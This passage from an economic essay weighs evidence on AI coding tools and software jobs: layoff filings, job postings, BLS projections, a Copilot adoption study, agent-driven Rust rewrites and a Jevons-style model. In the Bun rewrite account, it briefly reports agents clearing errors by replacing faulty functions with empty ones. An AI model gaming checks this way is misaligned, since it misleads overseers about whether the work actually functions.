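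Narayanan and Kapoor treat the second survey as evidence that executives believe misleading stories about AI. It can also support the conclusion that AI is causing job losses, since someone who loses a job because the boss expects AI to do it has lost it because of AI, even if the boss is wrong. Such cuts are weak evidence of what the tools can do, and employers may have to reverse them.

Since March 2025, New York has asked companies whether AI played a part in the mass layoffs they must report to the state. More than 160 companies filed reports in the first full year, and none ticked the box for AI. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had done so, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered. The true number is probably higher, because companies fill in the form themselves and may not want to admit replacing staff with software, but it would have to be much higher to support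 the headlines about AI layoffs.

Glassdoor's chief economist, Daniel Zhao, thinks many companies that blame AI for job cuts are moving money from one department to another (Gioino 2026, *Economic expansions don't die of old age; they're murdered*). If the money goes to AI systems, people have lost their jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work.

### The recovery in job postings

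Job postings for software developers provide more recent evidence than employment surveys, and they have been rising. The job site Indeed's index of these postings, set at 100 in February 2020, more than doubled by 2022. It then fell to about 65 in February 2025, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025). On 1 May 2026 it was 72.1, according to *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site.

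Indeed's research group, Hiring Lab, measures the rise in software job postings from late February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps while a person sets the task and checks the result. By June 2026 software postings had grown by almost 15%, while total postings had fallen by 7%. Gioino reports that total postings grew year on year in September 2026 for the first time since 2022, with software development among the fields leading the growth.

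The recovery in software job postings is weak evidence of a Jevons effect, in which cheaper code brings in so much new work that employers need more developers. The main reason is that the recovery started from such a low level. In June 2026, postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level and had regained less than a tenth of what they had lost since their 2022 peak.

A rise of this size could occur even if AI were reducing the demand for developers. Suppose employers had cut hiring too far by early 2025, when Indeed's index of postings stood at 63, and the index would have recovered to 90 by mid-2026 without AI. If AI then removed a fifth of that demand, the index would stand at 72. Postings would have risen by about 15%, as they did, but without AI they would have risen by about 43%. Identifying a Jevons effect therefore requires knowing what the level of postings would have been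 without the tools.

The pattern across occupations also looks like a rebound. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the occupations most exposed to AI generally lost the most job postings between 2022 and 2026 and gained the most in the last year of that period. The group suggests that AI's effect on jobs has changed, but an ordinary recovery could produce the same pattern, because occupations whose postings fell the most have the most room to rise.

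The new postings are also for a narrow set of jobs. Senior positions made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title made up 37%, with some jobs in both groups. The AI postings may reflect a boom in AI investment, which would create work for programmers even if their productivity had not changed. Gioino reports a shift toward senior jobs across all occupations. Since January 2025, senior postings have risen by 19.2%, while entry-level and mid-level postings have each fallen by about 4%.

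Finally, job postings do not always lead to hires. According to *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), engineering openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide rose by 44% between January 2024 and late 2026, while a separate dataset showed that hiring in the United States fell by 17%. Companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, fewer than half of the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak.

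Rachitsky thinks that good engineers have become harder to find. Alternatively, AI may have made advertisements so easy to write that employers post jobs they have little intention of filling, an effect Wiles and Horton found in a 2025 study. Growth in openings has also nearly stopped in Rachitsky's data, falling from 29% in 2024 to 15% in 2025 and 2.5% in the latest year.

Employers are advertising for more developers while cutting other postings, which they would be unlikely to do if coding agents were already replacing developers on a large scale. Finding evidence for a Jevons effect would require comparing employers that use the tools with similar ones that don't. Raymond and Dillon's study of companies that adopted the coding assistant GitHub Copilot comes closer to that.

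### Official projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers to grow by 10% between 2025 and 2035, much faster than employment as a whole. Wagedex, which republishes the Bureau's data, gives the figures for developers alone. O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends* gives the previous year's figures.

| Occupation | Period | Projected change | Jobs gained or lost |
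|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2024–34 | +16% | +267,600 |
| Software developers | 2025–35 | about +10% | +174,700 |
| Computer programmers | 2023–33 | −10% | |
| Computer programmers | 2024–34 | −6% | about −7,300 |

The Bureau cut its ten-year forecast of developer job growth by about a third in a single year. It expects about 95,300 openings for developers a year, with 82% of them to come from replacing people who change occupation or stop working rather than from job growth.

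The projected loss of programmer jobs is much smaller than the gain in developer jobs because so few people still have the job title "programmer". Routine coding is being automated, and Vault quotes the Labor Department as saying that developers and other workers are also doing more of the skilled programming themselves. That change was under way long before ChatGPT.

The Bureau does not treat exposure to AI as a forecast of job losses. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the Bureau rates both web developers and customer service representatives as having very high exposure, but expects the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4% and the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5%. The Bureau expects AI to support demand for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole, which it projects will grow by 7%.

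These projections reflect the Bureau's judgment about demand, so they aren't independent evidence that demand is elastic. They could also be badly wrong, as the Bureau's 1974 forecast of programmer numbers was about 25% too low. The new projection implies roughly 1.9 million developers in 2035. If it is too low by the same proportion, there will be about 2.5 million. If it is 25% too high, there will be about 1.5 million, fewer than today.

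## Hiring at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot

Payroll records and job postings don't show which employers use AI, but Raymond and Dillon had that information for one product, GitHub Copilot. Copilot is a coding assistant that suggests code as a programmer types and answers questions in a chat window. GitHub, a service where companies store their code and check changes to it, began selling Copilot to large companies in January 2023.

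Raymond and Dillon matched GitHub's sales records with employment histories that the data firm Revelio Labs compiles mainly from LinkedIn profiles. Their data cover 5,414 private firms from January 2021 to June 2025. These firms employed about 1.6 million technical workers in the United States, or 38% of the programming workforce, which they define broadly to include systems analysts, network administrators and computer managers.

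Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. Raymond, of MIT, acknowledges a Microsoft fellowship. It isn't clear which result would suit Microsoft, since evidence that Copilot reduces hiring could attract customers who want to save on wages but alarm others. The private sales records are a more practical concern, because outsiders can't easily repeat the work without them.

### Why adopters and non-adopters make a poor comparison

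Before Copilot went on sale, the firms that would buy it already differed from those that wouldn't, which complicates comparing the two groups. In September 2022 the eventual buyers had 10,754 employees on average and the others 4,218. Software engineers made up 6.9% of the buyers' staff and 3.7% of the others'. Over the previous year, the number of software engineers had grown by 15.6% at the buyers and 9.6% at the others.

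Raymond and Dillon show that such a comparison can support either side of the argument. After November 2022, technical hiring at the eventual buyers fell by about 10% relative to the other firms, while their technical headcount rose by about 7%. Both results come from the hiring boom of 2021, which was stronger at the buyers. Suppose a firm with 100 engineers normally hires 20 a year to replace 20 who leave. In the boom it hires 40 and grows to 120, and then it goes back to hiring 20. Its hiring has halved and its headcount has risen by a fifth without any effect from Copilot.

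A simple before-and-after comparison would be no better, because the monthly hiring rate at firms that never bought Copilot fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024.

### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

A fairer comparison needs firms that got Copilot at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. All the firms in the study already paid for GitHub's code storage, and their contracts came up for review about once a year. In a large company, lawyers, security staff and purchasing managers have to approve a new tool, and a scheduled review already brings them together. GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot went on sale, mostly based on the month each firm first signed up.

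A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to get Copilot earlier than a similar firm with a review in November. Until November, the later firm's hiring provides an estimate of how the earlier firm would have hired without Copilot.

The reviews affected purchases. In each month before a review, about 4% of the firms still without Copilot bought it, and the rate jumped in the month of the review. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for a review.

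Firms with early and late reviews were alike in hiring, staffing and industry. They differed in size because GitHub's sales staff had pursued the largest customers early in the calendar year. Allowing for different trends at large and small firms barely changed the results.

The method also assumes that a review affects hiring only through Copilot. That would be wrong if reviews coincided with annual budgets, when managers decide how many people to hire. Raymond and Dillon checked accountants, whose hiring should also fall if firms were cutting back generally, and found no decline after a review. They also reran the analysis as if the reviews had taken place a year earlier, before Copilot existed, and found no significant effect. This check is weaker because it covers only two quarters after the hypothetical reviews. By then hiring was about 3% lower, compared with 5% at the same point after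 the real reviews, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

### Fewer hires, and no more departures

Technical hiring began to fall about five months after a review. After twelve months, it was 7.6% lower than at firms whose reviews were still to come.

That average includes many firms whose decision the review did not change, because they would have bought Copilot anyway or did not buy it at all. If only about a fifth of firms bought Copilot because of the review, hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than the average. Raymond and Dillon calculate the fall by dividing the review's effect on hiring (−0.073 in logarithms) by its effect on adoption (0.215), both from their quarterly data. The result, −0.34, corresponds to a fall of 29%. A firm that would have hired about 55 technical workers a quarter hired about 39.

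| Quarterly hiring a year after the review, at firms that adopted because of it | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals are wide because the calculation combines the uncertainty of two estimates. The intervals for all technical workers and for junior engineers narrowly include no change. In July 2026 Raymond and Dillon had presented larger estimates, of 36% for all technical workers and 45% for junior software engineers. The 7.6% fall is more certain because it doesn't require the division, but it is only narrowly statistically distinguishable from zero.

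Departures did not rise detectably. The data rule out an increase of more than about 12% after a review, so these firms did not respond to Copilot with large layoffs. Advertised technical positions fell by about 14%, with no detectable change in how long each advertisement stayed up, so the firms were probably opening fewer positions rather than struggling to fill them.

Technical headcount did not change detectably either, but a year was too short to detect an effect of this size. The average firm had 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6% fall in hiring removes about 16 hires over a year, or 2% of the technical staff. The estimated fall in headcount was 1.6%. The fall in hiring would have to continue for about two years before the researchers could detect it in headcount. At the firms that adopted Copilot because of a review, the shortfall of 16 hires a quarter would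 come to 64 in a year, or nearly 8% of the average firm's technical staff.

### Junior and experienced engineers

To find out which jobs the firms had stopped filling, Raymond and Dillon measured how much coding each job involved. They used an AI model to estimate, from LinkedIn job descriptions from 2018 to 2022, the share of duties Copilot could help with, such as writing, testing and explaining code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality-assurance engineers. It was lower for people who run infrastructure or security and lowest, at 5%, for hardware and product designers.

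Hiring fell for junior workers in code-heavy jobs. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in all four of the most code-heavy roles and positive in the other four, while the estimates for experienced workers showed no such pattern. This comparison is better evidence than the 40% figure for junior software engineers alone because it uses all eight roles. "Junior" here covers interns, trainees and early-career staff, and the average junior software engineer had graduated nearly five years earlier.

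Code-heavy roles made up 72% of junior technical hires before firms adopted Copilot and an estimated 52% afterward. A 40% fall in code-heavy hiring would by itself reduce the share only to about 61%. The rest of the drop comes from an estimated rise in junior hiring for other technical roles, such as infrastructure and security. That estimate is imprecise, but if the rise is real, some entry-level jobs have moved to those roles rather than disappeared.

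The researchers could not detect a fall for experienced software engineers. Their estimate is a 15% decline, but the interval includes both a much larger decline and a large increase. After a review, newly hired experienced engineers had about 1.3 more years since graduation, and the share with a graduate degree rose by 4.7 percentage points. Firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside, while the number moving into these jobs from within the company held steady.

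One explanation is that coding is easier to separate from the rest of the work in a junior job than in a senior one. A junior engineer might spend a day writing a function that a senior colleague has described. With Copilot, the senior engineer can get a draft in a few minutes and correct it. Senior engineers also design the system, judge what customers need and take responsibility for the result, and these tasks are harder to hand over. Experiments have generally found that AI speeds up beginners the most, but employers may still need fewer of them.

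Raymond and Dillon found no shift of hiring towards India, the firms' main offshore location. After a review, hiring fell by about 6% in India and about 3% at home. But the uncertainty is so large that the researchers could not have detected even a one-third rise or fall in hiring in India.

### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

By coincidence, technical hiring across the whole sample also fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that slump to Copilot, depending on which firms they assume it affected. They get the lowest figure by applying the average effect of a review to every firm, and 19% by counting only firms that adopted because of a review. They get the highest by assuming that all adopters cut hiring as much as those firms did, including those keen enough to buy Copilot without a review. Even on that assumption, about half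 of the slump had other causes, such as interest rates and earlier overhiring.

These are established companies, 47 years old on average, with about 8,300 employees. A start-up has no large existing staff to reorganise and might use cheaper code to build more products and hire more people. The researchers also cannot tell what happened to the people these firms didn't hire. The effect on the economy would be smaller if some of them found work at smaller employers, and larger if the adopters took customers from rivals that then cut jobs.

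The comparison also ends after about a year, because by then nearly all the firms have had their reviews. After that, managers may have decided they had expected too much of Copilot and returned to hiring juniors, or they may have finished reorganising and cut more. The data don't cover coding agents either. The enterprise versions of Claude Code and Cursor, two of the best known, appeared only after June 2025.

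### Studies that find growth or no effect

In *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026) studied the same product and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared about 26,000 firms between 2018 and 2024 and found that adopters were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because of entry-level hiring. They work at LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft, so corporate ties cannot explain the disagreement.

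Part of the difference may come from what the studies measured. A large firm can cut its hiring by a third and still take on at least one engineer every month, and Raymond and Dillon also found no change in the chance of hiring anyone. Selection probably matters more. Carpanelli told Amor, in *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*, that early adopters were "not a random sample of firms" and that the extra hiring partly reflected this. The finding that gave her the most confidence was that firms with wider adoption hired more. But a fast-growing company needs more licences and more engineers, so that pattern could appear even if Copilot had no effect on hiring.

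Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, used payment records from Ramp, a corporate-card company that employs two of them. Among 21,559 US firms, those that spent the most on AI per employee increased their total staff by 10% over two years and their entry-level staff by 12%. Lighter spenders showed no significant change. Adopters were already larger and growing faster, so the researchers compared them with firms that adopted later. This makes the comparison fairer, but a firm may adopt AI just when it wins new customers or investment, which could also lead it to hire.

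The heavy spenders paid an average of $33.67 per employee a month at first, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. It seems more likely that expanding firms bought such subscriptions than that the subscriptions made their staff grow by 10%. The figures also cover every occupation, including sales and customer service, so they are weak evidence about programmers.

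Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed engineering teams at 718 firms up to March 2026, late enough to include coding agents. They found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, but could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. A fall of 2%, or even 8%, would fit their results, so the results don't contradict Raymond and Dillon.

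Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* gives much more precise estimates. It rules out effects of more than 2% on earnings and hours at Danish workplaces two years after ChatGPT's release. But it covers chatbot use at work in general, so a fall in the hiring of junior programmers would hardly affect the average.

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) supports the finding about juniors. It identified more than 10,000 US firms that had advertised for staff to build AI into their operations. Within six quarters, junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms, mostly because they hired fewer juniors, while senior employment kept growing. The researchers also compared junior with senior staff at the same firm, which removes the effect of the firm's overall growth. But the fall began in early 2023, before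 most companies could have automated much, so the researchers suspect that firms cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. If those expectations were too high, the fall could be temporary.

The evidence on junior hiring is mixed. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a finding by Iscenko and Curto Millet that postings for junior and senior jobs in highly exposed occupations have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. That could be true of the whole market even if Copilot reduced junior hiring at large adopters.

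Raymond and Dillon attribute the conflicting results to two errors. Studies that compare occupations can overstate losses by blaming AI for a slump in technology hiring, and studies that compare adopters with other firms can overstate gains by crediting AI with the adopters' earlier growth. This explanation fits the Copilot and Ramp studies well, and both errors appear in Raymond and Dillon's own data. It explains less about Chen and Stratton's null result, which may be too imprecise to reveal a modest fall.

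### What the result means for the Jevons argument

A Jevons effect depends on firms wanting much more software, but Raymond and Dillon could not observe how much the firms produced. The hiring they observed already reflected any extra demand, so any additional software the firms wanted within a year was not enough to keep junior hiring up. More projects should raise demand for both junior and experienced engineers, so extra demand may have helped keep experienced hiring steady.

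Chen and Stratton's results suggest why demand for software may not have responded much. After firms adopted coding agents, engineers added 30% more lines of code, but the number of finished tasks and projects did not rise significantly. Colleagues still had to review the code, which took longer and more often led to revisions. If firms finish little more software with the same staff, the cost of software cannot have fallen much, and customers have little reason to order more.

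The expected rise in output is small. If coding takes 30% of an engineer's time and becomes 30% faster, total output rises by about 7%. Chen and Stratton could rule out only increases above 12%, so they might have missed a 7% gain.

This makes the fall in junior hiring harder to explain as a simple saving of labour. With output per engineer up 7%, about 769 people could do the work of the average firm's 823 technical workers. That saving of 54 people is close to the yearly shortfall of 64 calculated above, so a firm might hire 40% fewer juniors for a short time to reach the smaller staff, but it would not need to do so permanently. Hiring could then recover. Alternatively, senior engineers may have permanently taken over some junior work, or managers may be preparing for better tools. Raymond and Dillon's data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

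This is also a narrow test of Jevons's argument. Three quarters of the firms are outside information technology, and many of them presumably write software mainly for their own use. Jevons accepted that employment might fall in one branch of industry while progress there created work in others. A new company that can now afford to build an application would not appear in the sample. But the result does count against the stronger claim that established employers immediately hire more programmers when code becomes cheaper.

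### Where experienced engineers come from

Experienced engineers start as junior ones, so a lasting fall in entry-level hiring would eventually reduce their number, though the effect may not show for years. Suppose that 100 juniors a year enter the trade, become experienced after five years and then work for another 25. There are then 2,500 experienced engineers at any time. If employers cut hiring to 60 juniors a year, that number stays the same for five years, then falls by 40 a year, reaching 2,300 ten years after the cut.

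If employers noticed a shortage in year eight and went back to hiring 100 juniors, the number of experienced engineers would still fall until year thirteen, when it would reach 2,180. The real decline would be smaller if only some employers cut back, as in Raymond and Dillon's data, or if more juniors entered through infrastructure and security jobs.

A company has little reason to prevent this on its own. Training a junior costs money and takes up senior colleagues' time, and the engineer may then leave for a competitor. Each company can save by hiring people trained elsewhere, but that stops working if most companies do it. The firms in the Copilot study hired fewer experienced engineers from outside but filled as many posts from within as before. If they want people who already know their systems, cutting junior hiring will leave them with fewer to promote.

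South Korea may offer an early example. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) describes how the country's leading technology companies stopped recruiting beginners in yearly groups and now hire experienced people as needed. Postings for information-technology jobs fell by 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% were for entry-level positions. According to the paper, it is hard to show how much of this AI caused.

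A shortage of experienced engineers would raise their pay, which would encourage more people to become programmers and more firms to train them. AI might also shorten the training, since beginners can ask Copilot to explain unfamiliar code, although those who accept its suggestions without understanding them may learn less. If later tools also reduced the demand for experienced engineers, there would be no shortage, but there would be fewer jobs for both junior and experienced engineers.

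## Where AI tools resemble earlier languages and where they differ

The number of paid programmers grew in the decades after FORTRAN, COBOL, BASIC, SQL and the fourth-generation languages appeared, but large firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer junior engineers. This contrast is due partly to the different periods and partly to the tools themselves.

### Six kinds of tool side by side

| Tool | Work it removed | Expected users | Actual users | Paid jobs in the US | What else changed |
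|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRAN (1957) | Coding in machine instructions | Engineers and scientists | Engineers, scientists and paid programmers | Computer jobs more than quadrupled in the 1960s | Computers went from several thousand to over 165,000 |
| COBOL (1959) | The same, for business programs | Beginners as writers, managers as readers | Paid programmers, many of them newly trained | The same growth | The same spread of computers |
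| BASIC (1964) | Details such as number types and print layouts | Students who would not work in computing | Students, schoolchildren, hobbyists and some professionals | Programmers increased by about 89% in the 1970s | Shared computers, then home computers |
| SQL (1974) | Finding a route through stored data | Accountants, planners and professional programmers | Mainly professionals, including data analysts | Computer occupations roughly doubled in the 1980s | Cheap minicomputers |
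| Fourth-generation languages (around 1980) | Writing out the steps of reports and standard programs | People outside computing, consultants and analysts | Office workers for one-off reports, professionals for small systems | The same growth | Personal computers and ready-made packages |
| AI coding tools (2020s) | Drafting code and, with agents, testing and correcting it | Programmers, then anyone | Programmers heavily, others to an uncertain extent | Growth in coders slowed from 4.9% to 1.0% a year | Higher interest rates, a tax change and the end of pandemic hiring |

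Each tool in the first five rows took over work that comes after someone decides what a program should do. Promoters expected people who weren't professional programmers to write programs, and many did, mostly small ones for their own use. Professionals used most of the same tools to build larger programs, and the number of paid programming jobs grew. Computers also became cheaper or more common each time, so no row shows the effect of the language alone.

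The last row is no better as a test, but it is probably biased in the opposite direction, because the shocks of 2022 would have reduced hiring even without AI. Comparing the rows directly therefore makes the old languages look better for employment than they were and AI tools look worse than they are.

AI tools also resemble earlier languages in what happened to the jobs closest to plain coding. The "coder" of the 1950s gave way to broader jobs, as the "computer programmer" has since 2000, while the wider occupation kept growing. Employers that adopted Copilot likewise cut hiring mainly in junior, code-heavy work.

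### What an agent does that a compiler does not

A compiler needs a complete program. If a statement is missing or badly formed, the compiler stops and reports an error, which a person has to fix. A coding agent starts from a request in ordinary language, writes the program, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again.

Suppose a payroll manager asks an AI agent for a program that calculates weekly pay from time sheets, but doesn't say how to handle missing time sheets, rounding or overtime. A COBOL programmer had to settle these points to write the program. The agent can look for the answers in the firm's documents, ask the manager or guess. If it guesses that overtime pays time and a half when the contract says double, the program runs without an error message but underpays people.

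Agents take over some of what Brooks called the essential part of programming, which he thought tools could not remove, but they need more checking than a compiler does. A compiler turns the same program into the same instructions each time, so programmers could stop reading its output once they trusted it, whereas an agent given the same request twice may write two different programs.

Agents also cover more kinds of work than fourth-generation languages did. Those languages made it easy to produce a salary report, but they were awkward for unusual calculations, and users still had to learn their commands. An agent can write COBOL, SQL or FOCUS for someone who knows none of them.

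### The argument for growth

Companies leave a lot of software work undone because it costs more than it is worth. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) supposes that a week's work can now clear 10 to 20 of the small bugs and minor improvements on every engineering team's list. The average US developer is paid about $2,850 a week. A fix worth $500 to the company would lose money if it took a week, but if an engineer can make 15 in that time, each costs $190 plus the charge for using the AI model. The engineer keeps the job, and the company gets work it would otherwise have gone without.

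The argument also depends on how much of the work needs people. Narayanan and Kapoor describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". For the payroll program, deciding means finding out what the pay rules are and which ones the program should handle. Delivering includes connecting it to the bank, making sure it is right and taking responsibility when it isn't. They think AI compresses the middle layer, and that better models alone will not automate the other two.

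Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, has said that chief executives overrate AI because they can build a quick prototype but don't see the remaining 90% of the work needed to finish the product. If his figure is right and agents do only the first 10%, output per engineer would rise by about 11%, too little to change the number of jobs much in either direction.

### The argument for replacement

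Even with a compiler, every program still needed a programmer. When customers ordered ten times as many programs, programmers had to write ten times as many, even if each took less time. Jevons's argument depends on this kind of link between software output and programmers' jobs. If an AI agent can do the programmer's part, customers can order ten times as much software without anyone hiring a programmer.

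In *Jevons Inversion*, written around New Year 2026, the blogger davidsj expects far more software engineering than ever, most of it by people who don't think of themselves as engineers. Someone who is competent with Excel understands data and conditions, can describe a tool and can tell whether it works. A program for one user also avoids most of the expense of commercial software, because it doesn't have to serve thousands of customers and nobody has to sell it or write its manual. Davidsj thinks the developers most at risk are those who build similar applications at one company after another, while databases, compilers and security systems will still need specialists.

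This argument holds even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that deciding and delivering are hard to automate. That would leave people with work to do on software, but it wouldn't show that those people must be programmers. The payroll manager already knows the overtime rules better than any developer does, and until now could do little with that knowledge except explain it to one. The growth argument also depends on programmers being better than managers at directing agents and checking their work. That is very likely for a program that pays 5,000 people every week, but not for a list of who is on leave next month.

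### Two large rewrites

The strongest evidence of what agents can do comes from rewriting existing programs in another language. Bun is a set of tools for running and packaging programs written in JavaScript, the main language of the web. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes using agents to move the 535,496-line program from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

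Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning, and another made the corrections. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies fixed. They then worked through Bun's existing tests, more than a million checks, until the new version passed on every type of computer that Bun supports.

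Sumner mostly watched the process and changed the instructions when it went wrong. At one point, copies of Claude were undoing each other's work, and at another they removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. He also read a good deal of the code. Willison (2026) called the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which suggests few people could have supervised it as well as he did.

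Sumner estimates that porting the program by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year, and says that they would never have done it and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. So the port put nobody out of work, and the new software exists only because writing it took less work. But one engineer did it in 11 days, about 1% of the labor Sumner estimates for a port by hand, so it created little work for programmers.

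The port saved a much smaller share of the money than of the labour. At average US pay, three developers cost about $444,000 a year. The port cost about $165,000 in model charges at list prices, plus about $4,500 for Sumner's time at the same rate of pay, which together is 38% of the cost by hand. If companies made the same savings on work they already pay for, they would have to order about 100 times as much of it to keep as many engineers busy. For a 62% fall in price to increase demand that much, the price elasticity of demand would have to be nearly 5. If engineers with this knowledge cost $400,000 a year each, the required elasticity would still be about 2.4.

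These figures overstate the saving in labour because they leave out the years Bun's team had spent writing tests, the 19 known faults the port introduced and the 11 rounds of security review that followed. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he used an Anthropic model before its release. Still, Claude Code has run on the port since June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

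GitHub rewrote the program that runs Copilot's agent sessions in a similar way, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents this as a rewrite that GitHub could not have afforded before agents. According to Engineer's Codex, Toub estimated that it took about $120,000 in model charges and three weeks of his own time, and thought that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. The project lasted about 14.5 weeks. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) describes 128 separate sets of changes, reviewed by people, that were made while GitHub continued to release new versions.

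GitHub promoted the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) describes this as true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the changes and built the parts that connect the new program to other languages. The three weeks do not include their time. If a team of five would have needed 18 months, or about 350 person-weeks, and the colleagues contributed 30 person-weeks, the labour would still have fallen by about 90%.

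The speed of Bun's AI rewrite also removed some work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite by hand that should take nine months often takes 18 or more, because other engineers keep adding features to the old version and the team has to add them to the new one too. Bun's rewrite took 11 days, which is too short for the old program to change much.

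### Work without an answer key

Rewrites suit agents unusually well. Engineer's Codex notes that the existing program serves as the specification, so agents can check their version against it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the deciding was already done, and Bun's tests covered much of the checking. Agents have the same advantage when translating an old COBOL payroll program, but not when writing a new firm's first one, because somebody has to discover the rules and there is no earlier program to check the result against. Even in a rewrite, agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down or tested.

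Over Christmas 2025, Davidsj had asked Claude Code to convert the database DuckDB to Rust. The agent finished the conversion, but most of the tests were still failing when he wrote about it. Sumner's port passed all of its tests less than five months later. The two programs are different, and Sumner had a newer model, a far more elaborate method and a deep knowledge of the code. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat an agent's failure at one time as a lasting limit.

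Maintaining a large program is more typical of professional work. In 2025, Microsoft began testing GitHub's coding agent on the core of .NET, which spans millions of lines and runs a great deal of other companies' software. A summary on daily.dev reports that over ten months the agent submitted 878 sets of changes and the team accepted 535. The success rate was 68%, apparently excluding changes that were still open. It was 85% for clean-up and 55% for speed improvements. The agent did well on clearly defined, mechanical tasks and badly on judgments about the program's overall structure. The bottleneck became reviewing code rather than writing it.

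These results, in which people still decided what to do and checked the work, fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They also resemble the finding that engineers with agents wrote more code without finishing significantly more projects. But most of the ten months came before the models that Sumner and Toub used.

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can deliver finished work that a client would accept on real freelance projects. Human judges compare each agent's result with a professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best score was 2.5% when the index began in October 2025 and 16.1% on 1 July 2026, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, reported a best score of 41.3%.

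Many of the projects are in design, architecture and animation, so the index is only indirect evidence about programmers. Each project also comes with a client's brief, so somebody has already decided what to make. But delivery includes producing something a client would accept, and a sixteenfold rise in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that better models don't help with delivery. Agents still fall short on 59 projects out of 100, and a client who can't tell which ones needs somebody to check them all.

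### Jobs that rise and then fall

The two arguments can both be right, at different times. Let f be the share of the work on a program that agents do, measured by what people would have charged for it. Suppose that agents do their share at 5% of the human cost, and that the price elasticity of demand for software is 1.5. As before, labour and agents are the only costs, pay stays the same and competition makes firms pass on every saving.

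A program that used to cost 1 now costs (1 − f) for people and 0.05f for agents. Buyers respond by taking more software, and people do the share (1 − f) of each program. Human employment is therefore

**(1 − f) × (1 − 0.95f)^(−1.5)**

| Share of work done by agents, f | Cost of a program | Software bought | Human employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 2.6 | 1.31 |
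| 0.9 | 0.15 | 18.1 | 1.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 32.8 | 1.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 68.9 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 89.4 | 0 |

Employment rises at first because people's pay makes up most of the price. When agents take over half of the work, the price nearly halves and buyers want 2.6 times as much software, so the total amount of work people do rises by about 30%. Once agents do 90% of the work, people's work costs 10% of the original price and agents' work costs 4.5%. At 99%, the figures are 1% and almost 5%. Handing over more work then barely lowers the price, so it brings in few new orders but still reduces the hours people work.

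The price can't fall below 0.05, so buyers purchase at most about 89 times as much software, but the human work in each program can fall to zero. Employment peaks when agents do a little under 90% of the work and programmers' pay is about 70% of the cost. Employment returns to its starting level when agents do about 98% of the work.

Weaving jobs fell because buyers no longer wanted much more cloth. In this example, employment falls even though the elasticity of demand stays at 1.5. A higher elasticity raises peak employment and delays the fall but does not prevent it. At an elasticity of 2, employment is still 2.8 times its original level when agents do 99% of the work, but it is zero when they do all of it.

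With compilers, f never reaches 1. People did less work on each program, but every program still took some, so elastic demand could keep adding jobs indefinitely. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a tenth of the work stays with people, human work in the example ends near its peak, 81% above where it started. Davidsj might accept that figure but add that most of the people doing the work are payroll managers and analysts.

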